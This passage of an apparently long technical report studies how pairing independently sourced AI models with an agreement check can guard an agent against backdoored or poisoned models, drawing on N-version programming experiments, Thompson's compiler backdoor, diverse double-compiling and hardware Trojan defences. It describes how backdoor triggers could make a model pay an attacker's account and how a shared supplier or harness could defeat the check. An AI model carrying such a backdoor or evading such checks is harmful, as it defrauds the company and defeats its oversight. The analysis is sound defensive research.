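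The hardest condition to verify is that the check covers every harmful action, because someone has to foresee what could do harm. The condition fails if a harmful action looks routine, if the comparison ignores a field that can carry stolen data, or if several harmless-looking steps add up to a harmful one. Even when all the conditions hold, both models can make the same mistake without a backdoor, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that an action is right.

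Two compromised models can still protect the company if their attackers are unrelated. Suppose one attacker has made Model A send money to account X when an invoice contains a certain delivery code, and another has made Model B send money to account Y when an invoice contains a certain phrase. If an invoice contains only the delivery code, Model B proposes the account on file and the check stops the payment. If it contains both triggers, the models propose different accounts and the check also stops the payment. This is why s counts only backdoors that respond to the same trigger, and b requires the same payload. A model could have several backdoors from unrelated attackers and still be a useful partner for Model A.

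This protection is weaker when there are few possible payloads. If Model B only approves or rejects Model A's proposals, two attackers who each want approval need the same output, although both triggers still have to be present. Unrelated attackers might also choose the same simple payload, such as deleting every file in a folder, and the same obvious trigger, such as New Year's Day. The worst case is a backdoor that makes a model follow any instruction placed after the trigger. If both models had one, an attacker who learned both triggers could put them on one invoice and tell both models to pay the same account.

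### Two models or three

Littlewood and Strigini describe voting as a trade-off between keeping dishonest voters from getting their way and making sure the group reaches a decision. Suppose the harness needs t matching proposals from n models before it acts. Up to t − 1 colluding models can't force an action, and up to n − t dissenting models can't prevent one if the rest agree.

| Models | Matching proposals needed | Colluding models that can't force an action | Dissenting models that can't stop one |
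|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

To be safe from f compromised models and keep working despite them, the harness needs at least f + 1 matching proposals even when f models dissent. That takes 2f + 1 models, or three when f is 1. If the company is willing to stop and ask a person when the models disagree, f + 1 models are enough.

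Adding a third model mainly reduces interruptions. If each clean model independently proposes the expected action 95% of the time, and their other proposals never match, requiring two of two models to agree stops about 98 of every 1,000 harmless actions, while requiring two of three stops about 7. The real gap would be smaller, because an input that leads one model to an unexpected proposal tends to do the same to the others.

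The extra model could also agree with Model A on a harmful action. Suppose Model C has the same values of s, b and e as Model B. If the weaknesses of B and C are unrelated, the chance of harm given a trigger rises from 0.041 to about 0.081. If B and C always go wrong together, it stays at about 0.041. These figures cover only attacks that start with Model A's backdoor, and B and C might also share a backdoor that A lacks. Counting all three pairs, two-of-three is up to three times as risky as two-of-two. Gashi and colleagues found that if each supplier has a chance q of being flawed and there are many suppliers to choose from, the chance that at least two of three are flawed is 3q² − 2q³. When q is 0.05, that chance is 0.7%, compared with 0.25% that both members of a pair are flawed and 5% that a single supplier is.

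Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, reached a similar conclusion about ordinary faults. He compared a majority vote of three programs with a pair that shuts the system down whenever its members disagree, as some reactor protection systems do. If each program has a 90% chance of being free of faults, the pair is safe 99% of the time and the majority vote 97%. If that chance is 50%, the figures are 75% and 50%. Bishop assumed that all faulty programs have the same fault, which is pessimistic for accidental faults but reasonable for a backdoor spread by one attacker.

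Majority voting does badly on inputs that most versions get wrong. On an input that 60% of versions fail, the majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, worse than a single version. Eckhardt and Lee showed that adding versions raises the failure rate further. Two versions would both fail on that input only 36% of the time. Choosing three very different models doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Littlewood and colleagues note that one can construct cases where a majority vote among versions from three different methods does worse than one among three versions from the same method.

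All this assumes that stopping is safe. It usually is for a payment, which can wait for someone in the accounts department, but not when an agent has to close a firewall port during an attack. In that case a backdoored model does harm just by refusing to agree, so three models are the better choice.

Using more models also exposes the data to more companies. Gashi and colleagues found that using three suppliers lowers the chance that an attacker can forge commands but raises the chance that at least one supplier leaks information. They calculated that when flawed suppliers are rare, three are better than one only if a forged command would do more than twice as much harm as a leak. That is probably true for an agent that can move money, but it might not be for one that mostly reads medical records.

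### Why some systems need four participants

Research on distributed systems often gives 3f + 1 as the number of participants needed to withstand f dishonest ones, or four to withstand one. That figure applies when no trusted party collects the votes. *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (2021) gives an example with three servers, one of them dishonest. Suppose the dishonest server tells one honest server that it proposes and votes to pay the paper supplier, and tells the other that it proposes and votes to pay the attacker. Each honest server counts two votes out of three, its own and the dishonest server's, so the two carry out different payments.

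Having 3f + 1 servers prevents this. The servers can't tell a silent server from a slow one, so they must be able to decide after hearing from n − f of them. Any two groups of that size share at least n − 2f members. Two conflicting payments can't both go through if the shared members always include an honest server, because an honest server won't vote for both. That requires n − 2f to be at least f + 1, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

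If a server can't send conflicting messages to the others, the groups need to share only one member, honest or not. Then n − 2f need only be 1, and 2f + 1 servers are enough. One way to prevent conflicting messages is to give each server a small tamper-proof counter that attaches a unique number to every proposal. *uBFT* (2022) notes that servers also need digital signatures, or something equivalent, so that one server can prove to another what a third has sent. *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (2019) proves that no design can work with fewer than 3f + 1 servers unless at least 2f + 1 of them have a component that can't behave dishonestly.

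In an agent that uses two models, the agreement check does the job of the counter. The models don't exchange votes. Each sends one proposal to the check, which makes a single decision, so Model A can't send conflicting proposals to different recipients. This is why two or three models are enough to withstand one backdoor, and why the agent's security depends so heavily on the check.

A company that does not want to trust a single machine with the check could run it on several machines with different owners. Those machines would have to agree on which proposals they had received. Tolerating one dishonest machine would require four machines in total, or three with trusted counters. The number of models could stay the same.

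## Experiments with independently written programs

In theory, two versions of a program could fail together on every hard input or on none, so only experiments can show how much their failures overlap in practice. Since the late 1970s, researchers have had separate people, and more recently separate AI models, write the same program. They then run every version on the same inputs and count how often several versions fail on one input.

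### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first large experiment designed to test whether independently written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program took up to 100 radar points, checked 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produced 241 true-or-false results, including the launch decision.

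Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson generated a different set for each program, because a common set would have filtered out the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or got any of the 241 results wrong.

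Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, or about 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?*, which calculates the number from the published failure counts. Knight and Leveson's test statistic, which measures how many standard deviations separate the observed count from the expected one, was 100.51. Any value above 2.33 would have let them reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

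On 361 inputs at least four programs failed, and on two of those inputs eight did. Programs written at different universities also failed together. One Virginia program and one California program both failed on 325 inputs, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent. Another Virginia program failed on only 71 inputs, and two California programs also failed on every one of them.

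The students' mistakes help explain this. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. One condition depends on whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The rest of their code differed, so the omission made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, but the first failed whenever the second did. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. In a questionnaire, the students also largely agreed on which parts of the task were hardest, as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's account of hard inputs.

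### The dispute over the result

The main critics were Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the method involves more than having several people write the same program. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a development process with diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules that isolate the teams. The critics considered Knight and Leveson's experiment a casual classroom exercise and believed a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into use. About five years after the experiment first appeared, Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

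Knight and Leveson's reply to their critics is convincing on procedure. They had followed the method as Avizienis had published it, and some of the programmers were 3,000 miles apart. The critics' experiments also used students. One participant in California had more than ten years of professional experience, yet that participant's program had failures that were correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student who had none. The critics thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few, but the students had already tested their programs, which later failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs. The figure was 27% in one of the critics' own experiments, although that team may have deliberately chosen difficult inputs.

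The critics also cited a later study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which used a 64-page specification rather than a six-page one. Its programmers rarely made identical mistakes. There was one matching pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance, and one more among the five that testing found afterwards. Knight and Leveson replied that the longer specification dictated the algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ. More importantly, the published papers did not indicate that anyone had measured whether the programs failed on the same inputs. In Knight and Leveson's own experiment, faults in seemingly unrelated parts of two programs had sometimes made both fail on the same input.

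Joseph's objection to Knight and Leveson's definition of failure matters most for agents. They counted a group of three programs as failing whenever two were wrong, even if the wrong answers differed. Joseph argued that only matching wrong answers do harm. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too, since otherwise a program that always stopped would count as perfectly reliable. Their definition is right for missile defence, but Joseph's suits an agent that can stop and ask. Using Joseph's definition would probably have made little difference in this experiment. Knight and Leveson later held a separate vote on each of the 241 results and got the same outcome. Each result is either true or false, so programs that are wrong about the same one have given the same wrong answer.

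A NASA-led group that included Kelly later repeated the test with 20 programs from four universities and also found that failures were not independent. The table compares the experiments for which the reply gives failure rates.

| Experiment | Programs | Test inputs | Average failure rate of one program | Average failure rate of three, by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 |
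| NASA and four universities | 20 | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 |
| Kelly's experiment at UCLA | 18 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Voting made Knight and Leveson's programs about 17 times more reliable and NASA's 30 times. If the failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment had been independent, at least two of the three programs would have failed together, defeating the majority vote, on only about one input in a million. Because the failures overlapped, the actual rate was roughly 40 times higher. The benefit of voting was still large, but a calculation that assumed independence would have greatly exaggerated it.

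Knight and Leveson claimed only that the programs did not fail independently on the one problem they studied, and their critics published nothing that contradicts this. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 experiment by a team that included Lyu as evidence that better training, a stable specification and a cleaner development protocol can sharply reduce the number of shared failures.

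### The same task given to coding agents

Forty years later, Ron and colleagues gave the launch-interceptor specification to AI coding agents. They ran 23 models, each through one of five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode), and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. That made 69 configurations, and 48 of them produced a program that passed 200 tests. Twelve of the other 21 never produced the required file, five wrote programs that crashed and only four wrote programs that gave a wrong answer.

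On one million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115.36 expected if the failures were independent. One very bad program distorts this ratio of 3.7, which looks much better than the students' ratio of ten. That program failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined, and its chance overlaps with them account for about 85 of the 115 expected cases. Ron and colleagues looked at each language separately and found 17 to 155 times as many joint failures as expected.

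Most of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the agents' programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points and checked whether it was small enough. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle with the longest side as its diameter will hold them, so these programs wrongly concluded that the points didn't fit. Agents from several vendors made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages. Only the programs written with OpenAI's Codex had no failures of any kind.

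The published counts include 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, and in 121 of those pairs the two failed on exactly the same inputs. With 21 faulty programs, this is possible only if 16 of them failed on an identical set of inputs. One mistake therefore affected a third of all the programs that had passed the acceptance tests.

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. Ron and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. However, much of the improvement came from outvoting the worst program, as the other 47 averaged only about 173 failures each.

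Most of the groups without failures also owed little to diversity. Since 27 of the 48 single programs never failed, 10,296 groups contained at least two perfect programs, which always win the vote. The other 7,000 groups contained two or three faulty programs, and only 1,548 of them had no failures on the million inputs. In those groups, the faulty programs failed on different inputs, so the other two programs outvoted each wrong answer.

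Voting worked better for the students' programs. They failed about 700 times per million inputs on average, and groups of three failed about 40 times. The agents' programs failed about 390 times on average, and groups of three failed 131 times. No single mistake was as widespread among the students' programs as among the agents'. Someone who measured only individual reliability would choose the agents' programs and end up with the less reliable voting system.

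An agreement check on two programs, by contrast, needs only one correct program to stop a wrong result. Of the 1,128 possible pairs of agents' programs, 918 contain at least one that never failed. However, in 120 pairs, about one in nine, both programs come from the group of 16 that share the circle mistake. Comparing them would almost certainly catch nothing, because both give the same wrong answer to the same question. This includes some pairs whose programs come from different vendors.

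Ron and colleagues generated one program per configuration for one problem, so another run would give somewhat different numbers. The specification has also been public for decades, so the models may have seen discussions of it or attempts at it in their training data.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

The result of an experiment on a single task may reflect one unusually tempting mistake in that task. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) covered a much wider range, with 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded the roughly 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. Each problem had about 30 tests on average, two-thirds of them edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

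Among programs that failed at least one test, 66% of pairs failed together on ordinary inputs significantly more often than chance would predict, and 72% did so on edge cases. The programs' failures were most alike on unusual inputs, where checking one program against another would be most useful.

Nogueira and colleagues then measured how much of the possible benefit majority voting delivered. Suppose a typical program solves 80% of problems, and voting would raise this to 95% if failures were independent but actually raises it to 86%. Voting has then achieved 6 of a possible 15 percentage points, or 40% of the possible gain. In the experiment, groups of three programs achieved 43% of the possible gain and groups of five achieved 44%. The share of problems solved rose only from 88% for one program to 90% for three and 91% for five.

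| How the group was made up | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All programs from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Programs from different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All programs in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Programs in different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All programs from one style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Programs from different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The choice of model mattered most. Running one model several times achieved about a quarter of the possible gain, and rewording the prompt hardly helped, so neither substitutes well for a second model. Some pairs of models did far better than others. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain in groups of three and 0.69 in groups of five. Weak models tended to resemble one another, and for one pair of small models, voting among five programs was worse than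 relying on one.

No group of models beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98, and the best pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97. A company that only wanted correct code would therefore do better to use the strongest model alone. That wouldn't protect it against backdoors, since a model can score highest on every ordinary test and still have one.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs by hand. In one problem, about whether values on a grid are connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of them had the same flaw, which was that they used overall quantities such as the grid's size and ignored how the values were arranged. The different failure patterns still help an agreement check, because it stops whenever only one of the two programs is wrong.

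These results come from mid-sized and older models because the largest were too expensive to include. Nogueira and colleagues also define independence as if every test within a category were equally hard, so some of the overlap they measured may come from difficult tests rather than from similarities between particular models. A company that relies on two models is exposed to the overlap whatever its cause.

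### Pairs in which one correct program is enough

Also in July 2026, Almeida and colleagues studied a design closer to an agreement check. They paired programs and counted a failure only when both were wrong on the same input, which assumes the system can safely stop when the two disagree.

The experiments used three contest problems from an online judge, a website that tests submitted solutions. The judge had kept thousands of human submissions for each problem from before language models were in use. For the problem called 3n+1, 15,295 human programs were usable. Fourteen language models also wrote up to 24,800 programs for each problem, in C, C++, Java and Pascal. The improvement from pairing programs is measured as the average failure rate of single programs divided by that of pairs. If single programs fail on one in 10,000 inputs and their failures are independent, the improvement would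 be a factor of 10,000.

| Problem and failure rate of single programs | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One human, one AI | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Every combination in the table did far better than a single program, but not as well as independent programs would. The best results came from pairing a human program with an AI one. Drawing pairs at random from a pool of both kinds did worse, with an improvement of 561 times on 3n+1, because many of those pairs contained two human programs. AI programs were not always more diverse than human ones. On the third problem, Factors and Factorials, two human programs gave an improvement of 2,093 times and two AI programs 1,206 times.

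The 3n+1 problem shows why human and AI programs complement each other. The program receives two whole numbers and searches the range between them. On 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs, programs written by people failed about 43% of the time, and programs from commercial models failed about 2.5% of the time. That is exactly the number of test inputs in which the first number is larger than the second, so many people probably assumed that the smaller number always came first. Smaller open-weight models also had trouble with these inputs. In some 3n+1 pools, human and AI programs failed together even less often than independent programs would, a possibility that Littlewood and Miller had allowed for in theory.

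Changing only the programming language helped more on the 3n+1 problem than in Nogueira and colleagues' study. When single programs failed on one in 20,000 inputs, pairing AI programs in C++ with AI programs in Java improved reliability by a factor of 44,378, more than twice the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. Pairing human programs in the same two languages improved it by a factor of 193. But in the launch-interceptor repetition, 81 of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. Whether a new language removes a mistake probably depends on whether the mistake lies in the code or in the understanding of the problem.

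Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that the very large improvement factors need caution. To reach a low average failure rate, they removed the worst programs until nearly all that remained were perfect on the test inputs, so the result depends on a handful of faulty programs. One pairing of human programs with open-weight models' programs had an improvement factor of more than 2.9 million, which they call deceptive. The open-weight models' programs failed so erratically that they rarely failed on the same inputs as the human programs, and nearly all of the pair's reliability came from the human program.

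### From accidental bugs to planted ones

The faults in these experiments were all accidental. People and models made the same mistakes because the same parts of a task were hard or easy to misread. But nothing about an ordinary invoice would lead a clean model to choose the attacker's account number, so shared difficulty may be a poor guide to how often a clean partner would propose the payload. The larger risk is that someone has poisoned both training pipelines, and counting accidental failures can't measure that. A poisoned program with a rare trigger could easily have been among the 27 that never failed.

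No one chose the inputs to make programs fail, either. A program with the circle mistake failed on about 419 of the million inputs. An attacker who knew about the mistake could send only inputs that trigger it, making all 16 programs fail every time.

The experiments also tested finished programs, which give the same answer to the same input, so researchers can run one a million times and record which inputs make it fail. A model that decides whether to pay an invoice may answer differently each time, and the text it reads may contain instructions. The launch-interceptor programs read only numbers and settings, so their input could not contain instructions to launch.

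## Precedents against planted faults: compilers and chips from several suppliers

Programmers working separately make the same accidental mistakes because they find the same things difficult. There is no similar reason for a fault planted by a saboteur to appear in a rival's product, and security engineers have relied on this to check compilers, chips and web servers.

### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

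A compiler turns human-readable source code into an executable that a computer can run. Compilers are programs too, and an older version usually compiles the next one. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained how he had exploited this in the C compiler for the Unix operating system. He added code that recognised the login program and altered it to accept a password he knew for any user. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second piece of code that recognised the compiler itself and put both pieces back whenever someone recompiled it. He compiled this version, installed it and deleted both additions from the source. Every compiler then built from the clean source with the installed compiler still had the backdoor.

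Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". Some researchers have proposed applying his problem to language models, where inspection can also miss what the system will do. According to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Thompson tried the attack on real users but never released the compiler outside. A bug made the compiler grow by one byte each time the users rebuilt it. They noticed and tinkered with it until it stopped reproducing the backdoor, but Thompson isn't sure they ever understood what they had found.

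In 2015 criminals used a simpler version of this attack, persuading developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software. The security firm FireEye estimated that the counterfeit added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps.

### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a way to detect this attack from an idea that Henry Spencer, another programmer, had described in a few sentences. The tester needs the suspect compiler, its source code and an unrelated compiler for the same language. If the suspect compiler was supposed to have compiled itself, there are three steps:

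1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the unrelated compiler. This produces a new compiler.
2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the result of the second step with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

The compiler from the first step won't match the suspect one, because two compilers translate the same source into different machine instructions. But both should behave as the source specifies, so they should produce the same output when they compile the same source. The second result should therefore match the suspect compiler exactly. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's additions, the files will differ, because the suspect compiler had no part in making the second result.

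Wheeler proved that the method works under certain assumptions. The unrelated compiler must translate the source correctly, and the compiler that the source describes must be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. The tester must also know how the supplier built the suspect compiler, and must run the test with tools that nobody has tampered with in a way that affects the result. The unrelated compiler can have its own backdoor as long as it doesn't affect this test. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source, so someone still has to check the source for malicious code.

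Wheeler argues that Knight and Leveson's finding that separately written programs fail together does not undermine this method. They tested programs on a million inputs, while his test has only one input that matters, the compiler's own source. A backdoor that reinserts itself also takes skilled programming, so two compilers are very unlikely to have the same one unless an attacker plants it in both.

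The tester can make that difficult by choosing the second compiler after the attack or writing one in secret. An attacker would then have to tamper with every compiler the tester might plausibly use. A company running an agent could keep its choice of second model secret, but it would probably choose one of a few leading models, which an attacker can guess. Wheeler also suggests using a compiler much older than the suspect one, because the older compiler's developers could hardly have prepared a trigger for a program that didn't exist yet. An older second model would not have learned from poisoned text published after its training, although it might make more mistakes.

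### What the tests found

Wheeler first tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler, using the much larger GCC as the unrelated compiler. The files initially differed for two harmless reasons. A bug in how tcc converted numbers made it write some instructions in a longer form than necessary. It also stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes without setting the last two, so they held stray values. After he worked around both problems, the files were identical.

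He then tested GCC with Intel's compiler. He had to build his own copy of GCC because Fedora, a Linux distribution, hadn't recorded enough detail for anyone to reproduce the copy it shipped. The files differed again. After a long search, he found that GCC's build process hadn't recompiled one library, so the finished program mixed the output of two compilers. Once he corrected this, the files matched bit for bit.

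The only malicious compiler in the tests was a small Lisp compiler that another researcher had written to demonstrate Thompson's attack. It passed the usual check of compiling its own source and reproducing itself. Wheeler's method rejected it and accepted the honest version, and the differences between the files pointed to the login program. All of the method's alarms about real compilers were false. Each false alarm took work to explain, but Wheeler could find and remove its cause. Two language models, however, may disagree about a harmless action for no reason that anyone can identify or fix.

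Wheeler knows of at least one case where others used the method. Developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler meant as a trustworthy starting point for building other software, rebuilt it on three Linux distributions with three versions of GCC. They later used tcc as well, and got an identical file each time. He considers this only limited evidence because the three versions of GCC are closely related. A check that used two models from one vendor would have the same weakness.

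### Chips made from several vendors' blocks

Chip designers license many ready-made circuit blocks, such as processor cores, from other companies. A vendor could hide a Trojan in a block by adding circuitry that corrupts the output when a rare trigger appears. The buyer usually has no clean version of the block for comparison, and Wheeler notes that contracts may forbid inspecting its internals. Checking the finished chip against its design is also difficult, because small manufacturing defects could look like tampering.

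*High-level synthesis for security and trust* (Rajendran, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) proposed running the same calculation on blocks from different vendors and comparing the results. High-level synthesis is software that turns a program-like description of a calculation into a circuit, deciding which block performs each operation and when. Engineers already had chips do a calculation twice and compare the results to catch random hardware errors, but repeating it on the same block would also repeat a Trojan's error.

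They also restrict which block performs each operation and which vendor supplies it, so that blocks from the same vendor can't collude. Swapping vendors at each operation isn't enough. Suppose a chip calculates (a + b) × c twice, once with vendor X's adder and vendor Y's multiplier, and once with Y's adder and X's multiplier. If X's adder gives 1,001 when the sum should be 1,000, and X's multiplier treats an incoming 1,000 as 1,001, both copies produce 1,001 × c and the comparison finds no difference. The designer could prevent this by having X supply all of one copy and Y all of the other, or by comparing the sums as well as the final results.

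An agent has the same weakness if Model A's developer also supplies the software that reads invoices for Model B. An attacker who compromised only that developer could make Model A propose the attacker's account number and make the software give Model B the same number. The supplier of a chip's synthesis software could undermine the whole chip, because that software decides where the blocks go, and the harness has a comparable role in an agent.

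Calculating everything twice takes about twice as many operations, so the chip needs roughly twice as many blocks or twice as much time, plus a circuit to compare the results. Rules about vendors can add to this, because an idle block may come from the wrong vendor for the next operation. Later work tried to reduce this overhead. For example, Sengupta, Bhadauria and Mohanty (2017) worked on a low-overhead duplicated design that meets limits set by the user. Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri, in *Building trustworthy systems using untrusted components*, extended the original approach by combining duplication and diversity with isolation.

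### Variants that one attack can't compromise

Buying from two vendors makes it less likely that the same attack works on both products, but doesn't rule it out. *N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes a way to rule it out for certain attacks by automatically altering one program to make two variants, instead of commissioning separate programs. The team, at the University of Virginia, included Knight, whose earlier experiment had shown how unreliable independent development could be.

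In one design, the first variant uses only memory addresses whose first binary digit is 0, and the second uses only addresses that start with 1. Both handle ordinary requests the same way. Many attacks trick a program into using a memory address that the attacker has supplied, but that address can be valid in only one of the variants. The other crashes, and the software monitoring both stops the attack before it can change anything outside the program. This works even if the attacker knows exactly how the variants differ.

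The second design labels every machine instruction, with a different label in each variant, so code injected by an attacker can have the right labels for only one variant. Each design protects against a single class of attack. Splitting the addresses doesn't stop an attack that uses only relative positions in memory, and a mistake in the program's logic is present in both variants. Covering n classes of attack in this way takes n + 1 variants.

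Software that compares even nearly identical programs can raise false alarms. In the team's first version, which ran the variants on separate machines, a web page containing the time or the machine's address could cause one. The team then moved both variants onto one machine and modified its operating system so that when both make the same request, such as reading a file, the system carries it out once and gives both the same result.

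With the split-address design, a lightly loaded web server took 17.6% longer to respond, and a saturated one handled 48% less traffic. Labelling instructions cut the saturated server's traffic by 63%.

Other researchers had already paired different vendors' web servers, which is closer to pairing two language models. Cox and colleagues describe the HACQIT project, which sent each request to both Apache and Microsoft's IIS. It compared only the status codes, which show whether a request succeeded, so it would have missed an attack that changed the content of a page. Another group compared the pages and needed an algorithm to sort harmless differences from suspicious ones. Unlike the engineered variants, such pairs can't guarantee protection against any class of attack, though they may catch attacks on a program's logic that the variants miss. Cox and colleagues therefore suggested running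 two variants alongside a third server from another vendor.

In *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, members of the same team (Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues) later addressed attacks that corrupt data. *n-m-Variant Systems* (2019) addresses the problem that a compromised server can alter stored data, and clean servers that read the data after a restart may become compromised too. Agents face the same problem, because an altered supplier record can mislead a clean model.

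### How language models compare

| Question | Compilers | Chip blocks | N-variant programs | Models in an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can code compare outputs exactly? | Yes, if the build is repeatable | Yes, for the same calculation | Yes, after allowing for the planned differences | Only for fixed fields, such as account numbers |
| Are the suppliers separate? | They can be | Yes, if vendors don't share designs | No, one team makes every variant | Different companies, but overlapping training data |
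| Can someone build in a useful difference? | Partly, by altering the source | Partly, through the choice of vendors | Yes, for a known class of attack | No known method covers all triggers |
| What does the check cost? | Two compilations per release, plus tracing mismatches | About twice the circuitry or time | About half the capacity of a busy server | A second model run for each consequential action |

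Exact comparison works for compilers because the source code determines the right output. An invoice determines the right account number in much the same way, so the precedent applies fairly well to payments, but not to free text such as the body of an email.

The nearest equivalent to Wheeler's test would be to retrain a suspect model from its original data and compare the weights. This would require the developer's data, a training process that gives exactly the same result every time, and paying for another full training run. It could reveal that someone had edited the weights after training, but not that someone had poisoned the data, because the retrained model would learn the same backdoor. Poisoned data is like malicious code written openly in the source, except that nobody can read billions of documents to find it.

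It is also harder to judge whether models come from separate sources than whether compilers do. Wheeler could argue that Intel's compiler probably contained little of GCC's code, because copying it into a proprietary product would have been a serious copyright infringement. No similar argument applies to training data, which rival developers can lawfully collect from the same web pages.

The biggest gap is in building variants that differ in a useful way. Cox and colleagues could build them because they knew something every attack in the class had to do, such as supply an address. A language model's trigger can be almost anything, and nobody knows how to train two capable models so that any trigger that works on one fails on the other.

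A company could still change the second model's input. Wheeler suggests renaming variables or reordering statements in source code to disrupt triggers in the unrelated compiler. The harness could similarly give Model B only the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount, which would remove a trigger hidden in the delivery code but not one based on the date. A developer training both models could also split the training documents between them, though an attacker could get around this by publishing the same poisoned text on many pages.

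A compiler needs checking only once per release, because anyone can then confirm that they have the same file. A company using two models has to compare every consequential action for as long as the agent runs, since any new input could contain the trigger. But it can skip routine steps, as Cox and colleagues did by comparing the variants only when they made requests to the operating system, not after every instruction.

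## Measurements of how often different models make the same mistake

A company can't inspect the training data behind two rival models, but it can give both the same questions and compare their mistakes. Researchers have done this on a large scale since 2025, mostly with multiple-choice tests, and found that models from different developers choose the same wrong answers far more often than chance would predict. Checking whether two models agree is therefore less useful for catching ordinary mistakes, but these shared errors are much weaker evidence about whether the models share a backdoor.

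### Wrong answers in common

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions they both get wrong. The answers come from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions). The paper excludes questions that either model answered correctly because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right.

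Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that picked among them at random would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers chance agreement to about 13%, and the average pair matched 42% of the time. Some of the gap between these rates and chance comes from the questions. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, so two people answering separately would probably also match more often than chance.

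They also rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared their ratings with those of 20 models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall in exact proportion.

When both models were wrong, two from the same developer gave the same answer slightly more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Sharing an architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two average ones. A company that pairs the leading models of two vendors should therefore expect them to match often when both are wrong, but they will both be wrong less often. Two models that are both wrong on 20% of questions and match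 on 60% of those give the same wrong answer to 12% of all questions. If they are both wrong on 5% and match on 75% of those, they give the same wrong answer to under 4% of all questions.

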